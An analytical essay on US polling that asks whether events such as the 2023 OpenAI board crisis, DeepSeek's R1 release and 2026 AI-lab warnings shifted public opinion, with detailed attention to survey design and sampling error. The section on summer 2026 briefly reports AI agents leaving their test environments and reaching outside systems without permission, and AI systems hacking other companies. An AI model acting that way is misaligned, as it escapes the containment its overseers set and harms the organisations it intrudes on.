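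This objection does little to support the opposite claim, that the statement worked. It also matters less to campaigners, since a rise in concern that faded by August would be no basis for a lasting movement. Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that there was no lasting rise, at least in the United States, where YouGov found no more concern about extinction in November than in April. Those polls can't show whether opinion moved in the first days of June, but this would not have been difficult to measure. Two polls as large as YouGov's in April, one on 29 May and one on 1 June, could have reliably detected a change of about 1.4 points.

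## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. By Monday, Altman was due to join Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff were in open revolt against the board. OpenAI reinstated Altman on 22 November.

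The timing of the crisis makes it better suited to a natural experiment than the warnings of that spring. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), called the dismissal "sudden and mostly unexplained". Hardly anyone outside the company could have changed their opinion in anticipation, and nobody picked the date to coincide with rising public interest in AI.

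The crisis is a hard test of whether events shift public opinion, because the news carried no clear message about AI risk. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), written before the outcome was known, lists personal rivalries, jeopardised stock sales and an ideological split as possible causes. It also notes that Ilya Sutskever, reportedly a key figure in the dismissal, led research on keeping AI safe. Some readers might have concluded that even insiders feared the technology, and others that the directors were incompetent. If equal numbers drew opposite lessons, average opinion might not have changed.

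Axios (2023) reported on 28 November that few American lawmakers had commented on what the instability at OpenAI meant for AI safety. One exception was Senator Amy Klobuchar, who argued that it showed the need for rules.

### The poll a week after Altman's return

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 1,238 registered voters online on 29 and 30 November. According to its *New Poll*, 59% thought that "the leadership chaos at OpenAI" increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% thought it reduced the need. The remaining 28% gave neither answer. The margin of error was 3.9 points, which is too small to cast doubt on the majority for "increases".

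The wording about leadership chaos comes from the institute's summary of the result, which doesn't quote the question. "Chaos" is a judgement, and if the question also used the word, it would have nudged respondents towards one answer.

The institute campaigns for caution. It describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, and says the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Its director, Daniel Colson, said the crisis had shown Americans that they can't rely on private industry to govern AI. Nothing suggests that the institute altered the figures, but it chose the question, and Colson treats the answers as evidence of how the crisis affected opinion.

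The 59% result is weak evidence that the crisis made voters more favourable to regulation, because a voter who already favoured regulation could truthfully say that the crisis increased the need for it. Even if all 59% had become more favourable, the question doesn't measure by how much.

### Why people misreport changes in their views

Perceived-change questions have a more general fault, which Graham and Coppock (2021) tested in a series of experiments in *Asking About Attitude Change*. To answer one, people must work out what they think now, imagine what they would have thought without the event, and compare the two. Many report their present opinion instead, which psychologists call response substitution.

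In one of the experiments, respondents read about a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied. When asked how the accusation affected them, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other respondents read the same description, randomly with or without the accusation, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation changed average support by 0.02 points among Democrats (standard error 0.32) and lowered it by 2.01 points among Republicans (standard error 0.33). Respondents' own accounts of how the accusation affected them therefore pointed to the wrong party, presumably because Democrats used the question to say they disliked the man and Republicans to say they would stand by him.

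Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the perceived-change question in that form, but the pattern held more widely. *Errata*, a note of corrections to the paper, recomputed the results and confirmed that perceived-change questions gave the opposite direction from the randomised experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. Guessing at random would be expected to get 10 wrong. Some of the experimental estimates were close to zero, where the sign is largely chance, but an alternative question format gave the opposite direction from the same experiments only 3 times.

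Graham and Coppock also let some respondents state their present opinion before asking whether it had changed. This reduced the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points (standard error 2), as one would expect if people had been using the question about change to express their present opinion.

Voters may have ignored the crisis and restated their general view of regulation when the AI Policy Institute asked them about OpenAI. The institute's earlier polls fit that explanation. In July 2023, 56% supported a federal agency for AI and 14% opposed one, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. That is close to the 59% and 13% after the crisis. The institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that in a poll about President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, 75% wanted the government to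 do more to regulate AI and only 6% thought it had done too much. The similar results don't prove that voters ignored the crisis, since the questions differ.

Some respondents may also have learned of the crisis from the questionnaire. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of American adults were not familiar with Altman in April 2026. People can hear that a technology company sacked its boss without remembering his name, and Altman may have been better known when these respondents were polled. Still, a sizeable minority had probably paid no attention to the crisis. It had no direct effect on them, and their answers were first reactions to the pollster's description of it.

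In an alternative that Graham and Coppock call the counterfactual format, the pollster reminds people of the event, asks for their present opinion, and then asks how they would have answered had they not known about the event. SurveyMonkey compared the formats after a new variant of COVID emerged. With the perceived-change question, 39% said they had become more concerned and 16% less concerned. With the counterfactual format, the figures were 17% and 8%.

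The AI Policy Institute could have used this format by adding one question, but it would not have replaced a poll from before the crisis because people are often wrong about what they would have thought. In the Minnesota experiment, Democrats' answers in the counterfactual format implied a loss of 0.49 points, although the experiment had found almost none.

### GPT-4o and the departures from OpenAI's safety team

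Six months later, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 18 May 2024 surveyed 1,089 registered voters about another week of news from OpenAI (margin of error 5.2 points). The company had released a new model, GPT-4o, and disbanded the team responsible for long-term safety. After watching videos of OpenAI's live demonstrations, 57% of respondents were worried and 24% were excited. The institute opened its announcement by reporting that the demonstration and release made nearly six in ten Americans "more worried", but the announcement gives no measurement of how worried respondents were before watching.

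An earlier poll is a good stand-in, though the institute doesn't mention it. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* gives results for 1,053 people polled on 3 May. It omits the year, which is almost certainly 2024 because the institute launched in the summer of 2023 and the poll was weighted to the 2020 election result. Asked about the growth of AI in general, 58% were concerned, 17% were excited and 26% were neutral. About the same share were worried after watching the GPT-4o videos fifteen days later. The questions differ too much for a proper estimate, but the results give no sign that the videos frightened anyone who was not already uneasy. If anything, excitement was higher after the videos.

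The pollsters also told respondents that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, and that the departing head of the safety team said the team had lacked resources while the company put new products first. In response, 47% said the developments made them view OpenAI less favourably, 9% said more favourably and 44% said they made no difference. The share who said that events at OpenAI increased the case for regulation was 59%, the same as after the board crisis.

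In the same poll, 52% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, while 54% had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because respondents had just heard damaging news about it and no such news about the other two.

The poll showed people videos and a summary of the news, so it resembles a survey experiment without a control group. If the institute had shown the material to a random half of its respondents, it could have estimated the effect on people who saw it. That estimate still would not measure the effect of GPT-4o's release on the public, because most people had presumably not watched the demonstrations.

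### Looking for the same question before and after

A better test of the board crisis is to compare answers to the same question before and after it. The AI Policy Institute polled voters in both September and December 2023, which may allow this comparison. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports the September survey of 1,118 voters, and the institute's *Poll* of 13 December covered 1,222.

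The institute's published findings from September and December have no question in common. In September it reported opinion on releasing powerful models openly, on whether AI's risks exceed its benefits, and on the motives of companies that advocate safety controls. The December findings concern the European Union's AI Act, dangerous virus research and AI-generated articles in *Sports Illustrated*, among other subjects. Both announcements link to fuller tables, which could contain a repeated question that the institute didn't publicise. The published findings alone provide no evidence of whether opinion changed between the two polls.

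In September, the institute asked whether AI companies should have to reserve a board seat for government regulators, and 66% said yes. Two months later, OpenAI was in turmoil because of its board. Repeating the question in December would have allowed a direct comparison, but only a fairly large change would have been detectable. The margins of error, 3.2 points in September and 4.2 in December, imply that the samples were about as informative as simple random samples of 940 and 540 people. With samples of those sizes, the institute could have reliably detected only a change of about 7 points or more.

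The AI Policy Institute did ask two other questions about slowing AI down both before and after the crisis. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled polls on AI, lists the earlier results among the institute's 2023 surveys with YouGov, which ran in July and September. The institute's *NEW POLL* of 1 January 2024 gives the later results, and the first question appeared again on 3 May.

| Poll | Good if AI progress stopped or significantly slowed | Go slowly / speed up | Margin of error |
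|---|---|---|---|
| July or September 2023 | 62% agree | 82% / 8% | 3.3 or 3.2 points |
| 1 January 2024 | 56% agree | 77% / 8% | 4.3 points |
| 3 May (2024) | 50% agree | no matching question | 4.9 points |

The margin for a difference between two separate polls combines their own margins. For the first question, using the July figure from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it is

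√(3.3² + 4.3²) = 5.4 points.

Agreement fell by 6 points (interval about −11 to −1), and the share who wanted to go slowly fell by 5 points (about −9 to −1). The second interval is narrower because sampling error is smaller when answers are so lopsided.

Both changes are in the opposite direction from what the November poll might lead people to expect. The results don't contradict each other, because a voter can want more regulation without wanting slower progress. But a large shift towards caution after the crisis would probably have had some effect on these answers.

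These polls do not establish that the crisis made Americans less cautious. YouGov ran the 2023 polls in the table, but the institute had used another platform, Lucid, for its survey on the executive order, so the January respondents may have come from a different source. They also answered on New Year's Day, when the sample may not be typical. The polls were at least three months apart, and the executive order and an international summit on AI safety also took place in that time. Agreement was another 6 points lower by May, which fits a gradual decline or a difference between survey suppliers better than a sudden change in November.

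Polls by other organisations don't show how the crisis affected opinion. YouGov found slightly less concern about AI ending the human race on 20 November than in April, but other news from those seven months could explain the change. XandY, a research firm, surveyed 1,527 American adults about AI from 18 to 21 November. Its interviews began the day after the board dismissed Altman, so researchers can't use the unexpected-event design, which also requires interviews from before the event.

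## The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost far less to train, and was free to download. The company's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 26 January, and technology shares fell sharply the next day. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, lost 17% of its value, or about $600 billion. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) shows that Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States climbed all week and peaked on 28 January.

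For a study of public opinion, 27 January is therefore a better date for the shock than 20 January. A survey that ended on the 21st came after the release but before most of the publicity, so it belongs with the "before" polls.

News of R1 could have pushed opinion in two directions. Someone who hears that China has caught up may decide that the United States must not slow down, and favour subsidies and lighter rules. Or the news may make AI itself more frightening, because anyone could now download a powerful model from a company outside the reach of American regulators, and so increase support for strict rules. People could also become more worried about China, and want to deny it American chips, without changing their minds about AI. To tell these reactions apart, a pollster has to make people choose between safety and speed at home, not just ask whether the United States should lead or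 whether China is a threat.

### Most voters had never heard of DeepSeek

The best evidence on how many people heard the news is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), for which Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February.

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27% | 7% |
| Somewhat familiar | 22% | 10% |
| Heard of it, but don't know much | 32% | 26% |
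| Never heard of it | 19% | 57% |

Almost everyone who had heard of DeepSeek (97%) had also heard of ChatGPT. The news seems to have mainly reached people who already knew something about AI and may have had fairly settled views.

Ipsos (2025) asked American adults a similar question about other news in the same week. Only 6% had never heard that the Philadelphia Eagles had won the Super Bowl, and 19% had never heard of the efforts to dismantle the US Agency for International Development. Awareness of DeepSeek was closest to awareness of a federal memo about giving more transport money to places with high marriage and birth rates, which 57% had never heard of.

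Recognition of DeepSeek does not seem to have grown much afterwards. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, found that 42% of registered voters had heard of it in March 2026, compared with 43% in February 2025. Their respondents ticked names on a list, and this difference in format could hide a small change. Only 1.8% ticked a made-up company, which suggests that few people claim to recognise names they don't know.

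The awareness figure limits how much national opinion could have changed. Assuming that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before January,

population effect = 0.43 × effect per exposed person.

If the news moved everyone who heard it by an average of 10 points, a large effect for a business story that many people noticed in passing, opinion across the whole population would shift by 4.3 points. A pollster would need about 2,100 people in each sample to reliably detect that shift on a question that splits people evenly. If only the 17% who were at least somewhat familiar with DeepSeek had learned enough to change their minds, the same 10-point change among them would shift the population by 1.7 points, and each sample would need about 13,600 people.

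The true reach may have been wider than 43%, since some people probably heard that a Chinese chatbot had caused stocks to fall but never learned its name or soon forgot it. If 60% of voters had heard the news, and it shifted opinion by 10 points among those who heard it, the shift across all voters would be 6 points. A much larger shift is hard to reach without assuming that the news had an unusually strong effect on the people who heard it.

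### The AI Policy Institute's January poll was a "before" poll

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025. Asked how the United States should keep its lead over China in AI, 45% preferred export controls and security requirements, 25% preferred subsidies and limits on regulation, and 30% were not sure. The interviews ended six days before the fall in share prices, so the poll does not measure the public's reaction to DeepSeek.

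The question is also a poor measure of whether people put safety before speed, because it presents both options as ways to stay ahead of China. A voter who wanted to win the race could choose export controls. Each option combines two policies, so someone who wanted both subsidies and export controls had no suitable answer.

The institute, which campaigns for caution, had asked about racing more directly in late June 2024. In that poll of 1,040 people, reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The question would have made a good baseline for measuring DeepSeek's effect on opinion, but the institute didn't include it among the twelve it asked in January.

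One question appears in both polls, apparently in the same form. Each time, 63% said that exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries should be illegal. The margin of error for the difference is about 5 points. Both polls came before 27 January, so they can't measure DeepSeek's effect, but they suggest that there was no strong trend on this question beforehand. If the institute had asked again soon afterwards, a large change would have been fairly easy to notice.

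General feelings about AI were less stable. Between the institute's May 2024 and January 2025 polls, concern about the growth of AI fell from 58% to 50%, and excitement rose from 17% to 25%. The 8-point fall in concern has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the institute had asked this question in February instead of January, the fall in concern since May would have looked like an effect of DeepSeek's release, even though it had already happened.

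Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in the January poll, 73% also preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board approving each advanced model before release, while 7% preferred no regulation of developers. The wording favoured mandates because it mentioned preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks but none of the drawbacks. Even so, support for leaving developers unregulated started so low that a repeat of the question should have shown any strong reaction in favour of racing.

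### One pollster on both sides of the crash

Ipsos happened to interview 1,085 American adults on 14 and 15 January and another 1,080 on 28 and 29 January, just after share prices fell. Ipsos (2025) recruited both samples in the same way and asked how familiar they were with the concept of AI. In the first sample, 73% said they were at least somewhat familiar, compared with 71% in the second. The margin of error for the difference is at least 5 points, so the news caused no large increase in how familiar people felt with AI.

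The share who were "very familiar" fell from an unusually high 27% in January to a more normal 22%. Ipsos had asked the question 29 times before, and the share had never been above 25%. Without those earlier polls, the drop could be mistaken for evidence that DeepSeek had made people realise how little they understood.

Unfortunately, familiarity is not an opinion about risk, and Ipsos put its questions about nervousness and regulation only to the later sample. The earlier figures for comparison are much older:

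| | Earlier poll | 28–29 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services using AI make me nervous | 59% (December 2023) | 63% |
| Products and services using AI make me excited | 39% (December 2023) | 40% |
| Don't trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 43% (December 2023) | 55% |
| Government should have a major role in overseeing AI | 38% (April 2023) | 43% |

The two readings on nervousness were taken nearly 14 months apart, and all but the last two days of that period were before the crash. The 4-point rise in nervousness is also within the margin of error and may not reflect growing fear. The share who disagreed that AI made them nervous rose too, from 28% to 31%, because fewer people answered "don't know". Among those who gave an opinion, about two-thirds were nervous at each reading. The share who distrusted companies with personal data rose by more than chance would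 likely produce, but there is no way to tell when the increase happened.

Other AI stories were in the news at the same time as DeepSeek. Ipsos explains in *Americans still have a complicated relationship with AI* that it asked about AI that week because of DeepSeek, an executive order in which Trump reversed some of Biden's AI policies, and Trump's announcement of a huge investment in AI infrastructure. Trump had taken office on 20 January, the day R1 came out.

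On a question unrelated to AI, the share of Americans who felt hopeful about their own future fell from 84% to 77% between the two January polls, which is probably too large a fall to be chance. R1 is very unlikely to have caused it, and the change of president is a more plausible explanation. Even if Ipsos had asked about nervousness about AI in both polls and found a rise of 5 points, we wouldn't know whether people had become more nervous about AI or gloomier in general.

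### The February polls and what they can be compared with

Two days after the crash, the polling firm TIPP began a survey of 1,478 adults for Issues & Insights, an online opinion outlet run by former editorial-page journalists from *Investor's Business Daily*. The outlet's *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that 60% were concerned about China surpassing the United States in AI and that 54% wanted the government to invest more in AI to stay competitive. The article treats DeepSeek as a wake-up call for ordinary Americans, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik was in 1957.

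This was the right moment to ask, but the article gives no earlier figures for either question. The concern can't all have come from DeepSeek. If 43% of people had heard of the company and 60% were concerned, at least 17% were concerned without having heard of it. The real figure is probably much higher, since it would be 17% only if everyone who had heard of DeepSeek was concerned. The two polls covered slightly different populations, but only a very large difference would change the conclusion.

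The investment question comes closer to measuring support for racing, but it doesn't mention safety. A person may want the government to spend more on AI and also to regulate it strictly.

Two weeks later, Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 74% of voters were very or somewhat concerned that China's rapid advances in AI could threaten national security. The rise from 60% to 74% is not evidence that alarm was spreading, because one question was about China overtaking the United States and the other was about national security. Earlier in the questionnaire, Morning Consult had also told respondents that China's latest models were now "on par" with American ones. It then asked which of three statements came closest to their view, and two of the three described a threat from China. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for safeguards on AI and tighter controls on chip exports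 to China, so high concern about China helps its case.

It is just as easy to mistake the questions on exports for a series. The last row below comes from the *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) by the Reagan Foundation, which promotes a strong American military.

| Poll | What the US would withhold | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | powerful AI models | 63% | 14% |
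| AI Policy Institute, 19–21 January 2025 | powerful AI models | 63% | 15% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 13–15 February 2025 | high-end chips | 72% | 10% |
| Reagan Foundation, October–November 2025 | the most advanced AI chips | 65% | 30% |

The first two questions concern models and the others concern chips, so the percentages in favour don't show that support surged after DeepSeek and later faded. The wording also differed. The AI Policy Institute's January question included arguments for and against a ban. Morning Consult began its question by stating that China relied on American-designed chips to build its models, and gave no opposing argument. The Reagan Foundation's question mentioned limiting American companies, which may be why opposition was three times as high. Only the first two rows can be compared, and both polls came too early to measure the reaction to R1.

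The Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) may be the most useful of the February polls, because its sponsor, a free-market think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, had no obvious reason to make regulation look popular. Of the 1,170 likely voters surveyed from 6 to 10 February, 73% said it was important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 45% said it was very important. Yet 57% wanted more regulation of AI and only 7% wanted less. Among Republicans, who cared most about leading, 51% wanted more regulation and 9% wanted less.

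The report includes no earlier Cicero figure, so the poll can't show whether DeepSeek reduced support for regulation. But ten days after the crash, only 7% of respondents favoured cutting regulation. That share would probably have been higher if the news had persuaded many people that regulation would let China take the lead.

### Safety against speed in the rest of 2025

A public reaction might also have taken months to build, as politicians and companies used DeepSeek to argue against regulation. Three polls offered a choice between caution and speed, each with different wording.

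| Poll | Chose caution | Chose speed | Was China or another country mentioned in the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 50% | 23% | yes |
| Gallup, 2025 | 80% | 9% | no |
| Fox News, December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% | yes |

Vigers and Lall describe the Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American technological leadership, so one would not expect it to have engineered the preference for safety rules.

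Gallup's wording makes the safety option easy to choose. Keeping existing rules sounds less drastic than imposing new ones, and the option also includes data security, which appeals to people who have never thought about dangerous AI. The question also leaves out China, which DeepSeek's release should have made a more important consideration.

The Fox News question is a better test because one of its answer options included the argument for racing. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that about eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Almost nobody seems to have been undecided, whereas about a quarter of respondents chose neither option in the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll. With fewer people undecided, one would expect a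 higher share for racing even if opinion had not changed, but the share was about the same in both polls.

The two questions are too different to show that support for racing stayed level. The cautious option in 2024 was to prevent any country from building a powerful system. Some people who rejected that may have accepted the less demanding option of careful development in 2025. But if DeepSeek had persuaded an extra fifth of voters to support racing, such low support in December would be surprising.

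The Fox poll also found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. That period is far too long to attribute the rise to DeepSeek's release, though the rise is consistent with news of powerful AI making people more afraid of it.

Other pollsters found strong support for American leadership but didn't ask what people would give up for it. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes a survey of 2,000 adults that spring, in which 72% rated the importance of leading in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. This doesn't follow, because the Gallup and Cicero results show that most people can want to lead and still want strict rules.

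RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI applications, including DeepSeek, cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. If hearing about DeepSeek had made people much more afraid of China, the more familiar group would probably have been more worried. This is a weak test because the question combined DeepSeek with ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and people who follow technology differ from others in many ways.

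The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults that summer. Majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but they still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for regulating AI.

The clearest sign of a shift towards competition is increased support for military AI. In the Reagan Foundation's survey, 27% thought it a good idea to integrate more AI into military systems, up 7 points from November 2023. Support rose to just under 40% when respondents heard that military AI could bring an advantage over China, and to a similar level when they heard that humans would keep oversight of it. The two-year gap between surveys again makes it impossible to isolate DeepSeek's effect.

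### Share prices had a baseline and opinion did not

Investors' reaction is much easier to measure. Zhao compared each American company's daily return on its shares with the return one would expect from movements in the wider market. Adding up the differences over the days of the event gives the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = Σ (actual return − expected return).

From 21 to 28 January, this was −4.6% for companies that develop generative AI or supply its hardware. Zhao then divided companies that might use generative AI by how often it had come up in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Those that had discussed it more gained 1.2% relative to the rest, presumably because investors expected a cheap, downloadable model to help them.

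This is a difference-in-differences analysis with several of the checks that the opinion polls lack. Zhao repeated the comparison for the six trading days before the release and found no significant difference, which is evidence against a pre-trend. Because Trump's inauguration was on the day of the release, Zhao also sorted companies by how often they had discussed tariffs or the presidential election, and again found nothing significant. These tests are possible because the stock exchange records a price for every company on every trading day, whether or not anyone expects news.

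However, share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, not public opinion. Nvidia's shares may have fallen only because investors thought cheaper models would need fewer chips. That could happen without anyone becoming more afraid of AI or more eager to race China.

Pollsters had little data to compare with those share prices. Pew Research Center's *Chinese company DeepSeek bursts onto the AI scene* (2025), published on 30 January, used a 2023 survey in which 66% of Americans rated China's technological achievements as above average or the best among wealthy nations, while 56% said the same of their own country's. News that a Chinese company had built a good chatbot may therefore have surprised investors more than the public. By June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans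 think about the global AI race* (2026), but the question was different, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

DeepSeek probably did not cause a large and lasting swing towards racing. Too few people had heard of it, and demand for looser rules was low both in the weeks after the crash and at the end of the year. All of these polls are consistent with a change of 2 to 4 points in either direction, and the awareness figures suggest that an effect of about that size was the most one could reasonably expect.

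## The lab incidents and warnings of summer and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies reported serious incidents with their own systems, and in September some of their most senior people asked for development to slow down. The news reached far more Americans than the release of DeepSeek's R1 had, and its message about risk was much clearer than that of the OpenAI board crisis. Ipsos, polling for Reuters, and Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the September warnings. The share of negative answers rose slightly in the Ipsos polls and did not rise in Quinnipiac's.

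### From the July disclosures to the calls for a slowdown

In July, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

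OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. Three days later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes his post and the resignation that followed it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and was staying, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now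 Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

These events make a less clean natural experiment than Altman's dismissal in 2023, because the people involved chose when to speak. Coxon resigned five days after Astra's release, when attention to AI was already high. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. A poll comparing August with late September measures the effect of all this news together. Some people who became more negative may have been reacting to what the new models could do, without having heard of Coxon.

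### How many people heard the warnings

By the evening of 9 September, Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither figure measures the share of Americans who heard the warning, because X has users worldwide and one person can view a post several times. Even if all 100 million were American adults, they would be well under half of the adult population.

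A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September is more useful. Of the 1,277 American adults polled, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). By comparison, 43% of voters had heard of DeepSeek in February 2025.

The 69% may overstate how many people learned anything from the news. Someone who had seen one headline could truthfully say yes, and Reuters doesn't report how closely people had followed the story. The question also covers all the companies' calls for restraint, so it doesn't show how many people knew about Coxon or the July incidents.

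Some people had already heard similar calls from the July petition or the 2023 pause letter, so the September news probably raised exposure by less than 69 points. If 30% would already have answered yes in August, exposure rose by 39 points. If exposure shifts opinion by an average of 10 points among the people newly exposed, national opinion would then shift by 3.9 points instead of 6.9.

Amrith Ramkumar, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, told PBS News Hour that the warning got widespread attention partly because Coxon was quitting the industry and partly because AI systems had recently hacked other companies. If that is right, some of the effect of the July disclosures came in September, when they made the warning easier to believe. Researchers can't separate the effects of the disclosures and the warning just by comparing polls from different dates.

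### A 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series

In March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos began asking Americans what impact AI was having on society. The share who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in September. The August figure probably comes from the political poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted among 1,215 adults from 21 to 24 August. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the standard error of the change is

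√[ 0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277 ] = 1.9 points.

The published margins of error, 2.9 and 3 points, are slightly wider than simple random sampling would give, and raise the standard error of the change to about 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in seven. Rounding adds some doubt too, since the unrounded change could be anywhere between 2 and 4 points.

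The rise could therefore be chance. But the polls don't show that opinion stayed the same either, since samples of this size would detect a real 3-point rise only about three times in ten.

Reuters also reports that 39% was the highest figure since the question began, but this is limited evidence that events changed opinion. If Ipsos asked every month from March to September, there were seven readings, and the last would be the highest one time in seven by chance even if opinion had not changed. If opinion was drifting steadily upwards, new highs would be common even in months without important news.

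The August poll is a reasonable baseline for the September warnings but a poor one for the lab incidents, because it came after the July disclosures. The 36% probably already reflects people's reactions to those disclosures. Measuring the effect of the incidents would require comparing the June and August readings. However, Axios places the OpenAI incident in August, and if that is right, some respondents may have heard about it only after they had answered.

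In September, half of respondents were unsure about AI's impact or did not answer, and only 11% called it positive. Some of the rise in negative answers may have come from people who previously had no firm view, without many optimists changing their minds.

The poll puts a rough limit on how persuasive the warnings were. If opinion would otherwise have stayed level, the top of the interval is a 7-point rise, or 10 points (7 / 0.69) among people who followed the news. The central estimate is 4.3 points (3 / 0.69). Both figures assume that nobody had followed such calls before September. If exposure rose by only 39 points, the limit would be 18 points and the central estimate 7.7.

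### Quinnipiac found no rise

Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the latest from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Release date | More good | More harm | No opinion | More harm, among those with an opinion |
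|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 54% |
| 30 March 2026 | 34% | 55% | 11% | 62% |
| 30 September 2026 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 61% |

The share expecting more harm fell by 2 points between March and September. Quinnipiac's March telephone poll surveyed 1,397 adults, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). If the September poll was about as large, the change has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2, before allowing for weighting. A large rise in pessimism on this question is therefore unlikely.

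This comparison covers a longer period than the Reuters/Ipsos one and includes both the July disclosures and the September warnings. Quinnipiac published nothing on this question in between, so a summer rise is possible, but it would have had to reverse a spring fall of about the same size.

The big change came before any of these events. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm grew by 11 points, or about 1 point a month. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 61% by September. Measured against that trend, the warnings would appear to have made Americans 8 points less pessimistic, which is hard to believe. The rise had probably slowed for other reasons. Part of the rise came from people forming an opinion for the first time, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and that could not continue for long.

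The two series may differ because they measure different things. A person can believe AI is dangerous for society without expecting it to harm their own daily life. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them personally. Warnings about superhuman systems are mostly about society, so they would more naturally affect answers to questions about society than to questions about personal harm.

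Sampling error is another possible explanation. A 3-point rise and a 2-point fall differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. If both questions measured the same opinion and nothing changed between March and August, the two results would average to a rise of half a point, with an interval from about −2 to 3.

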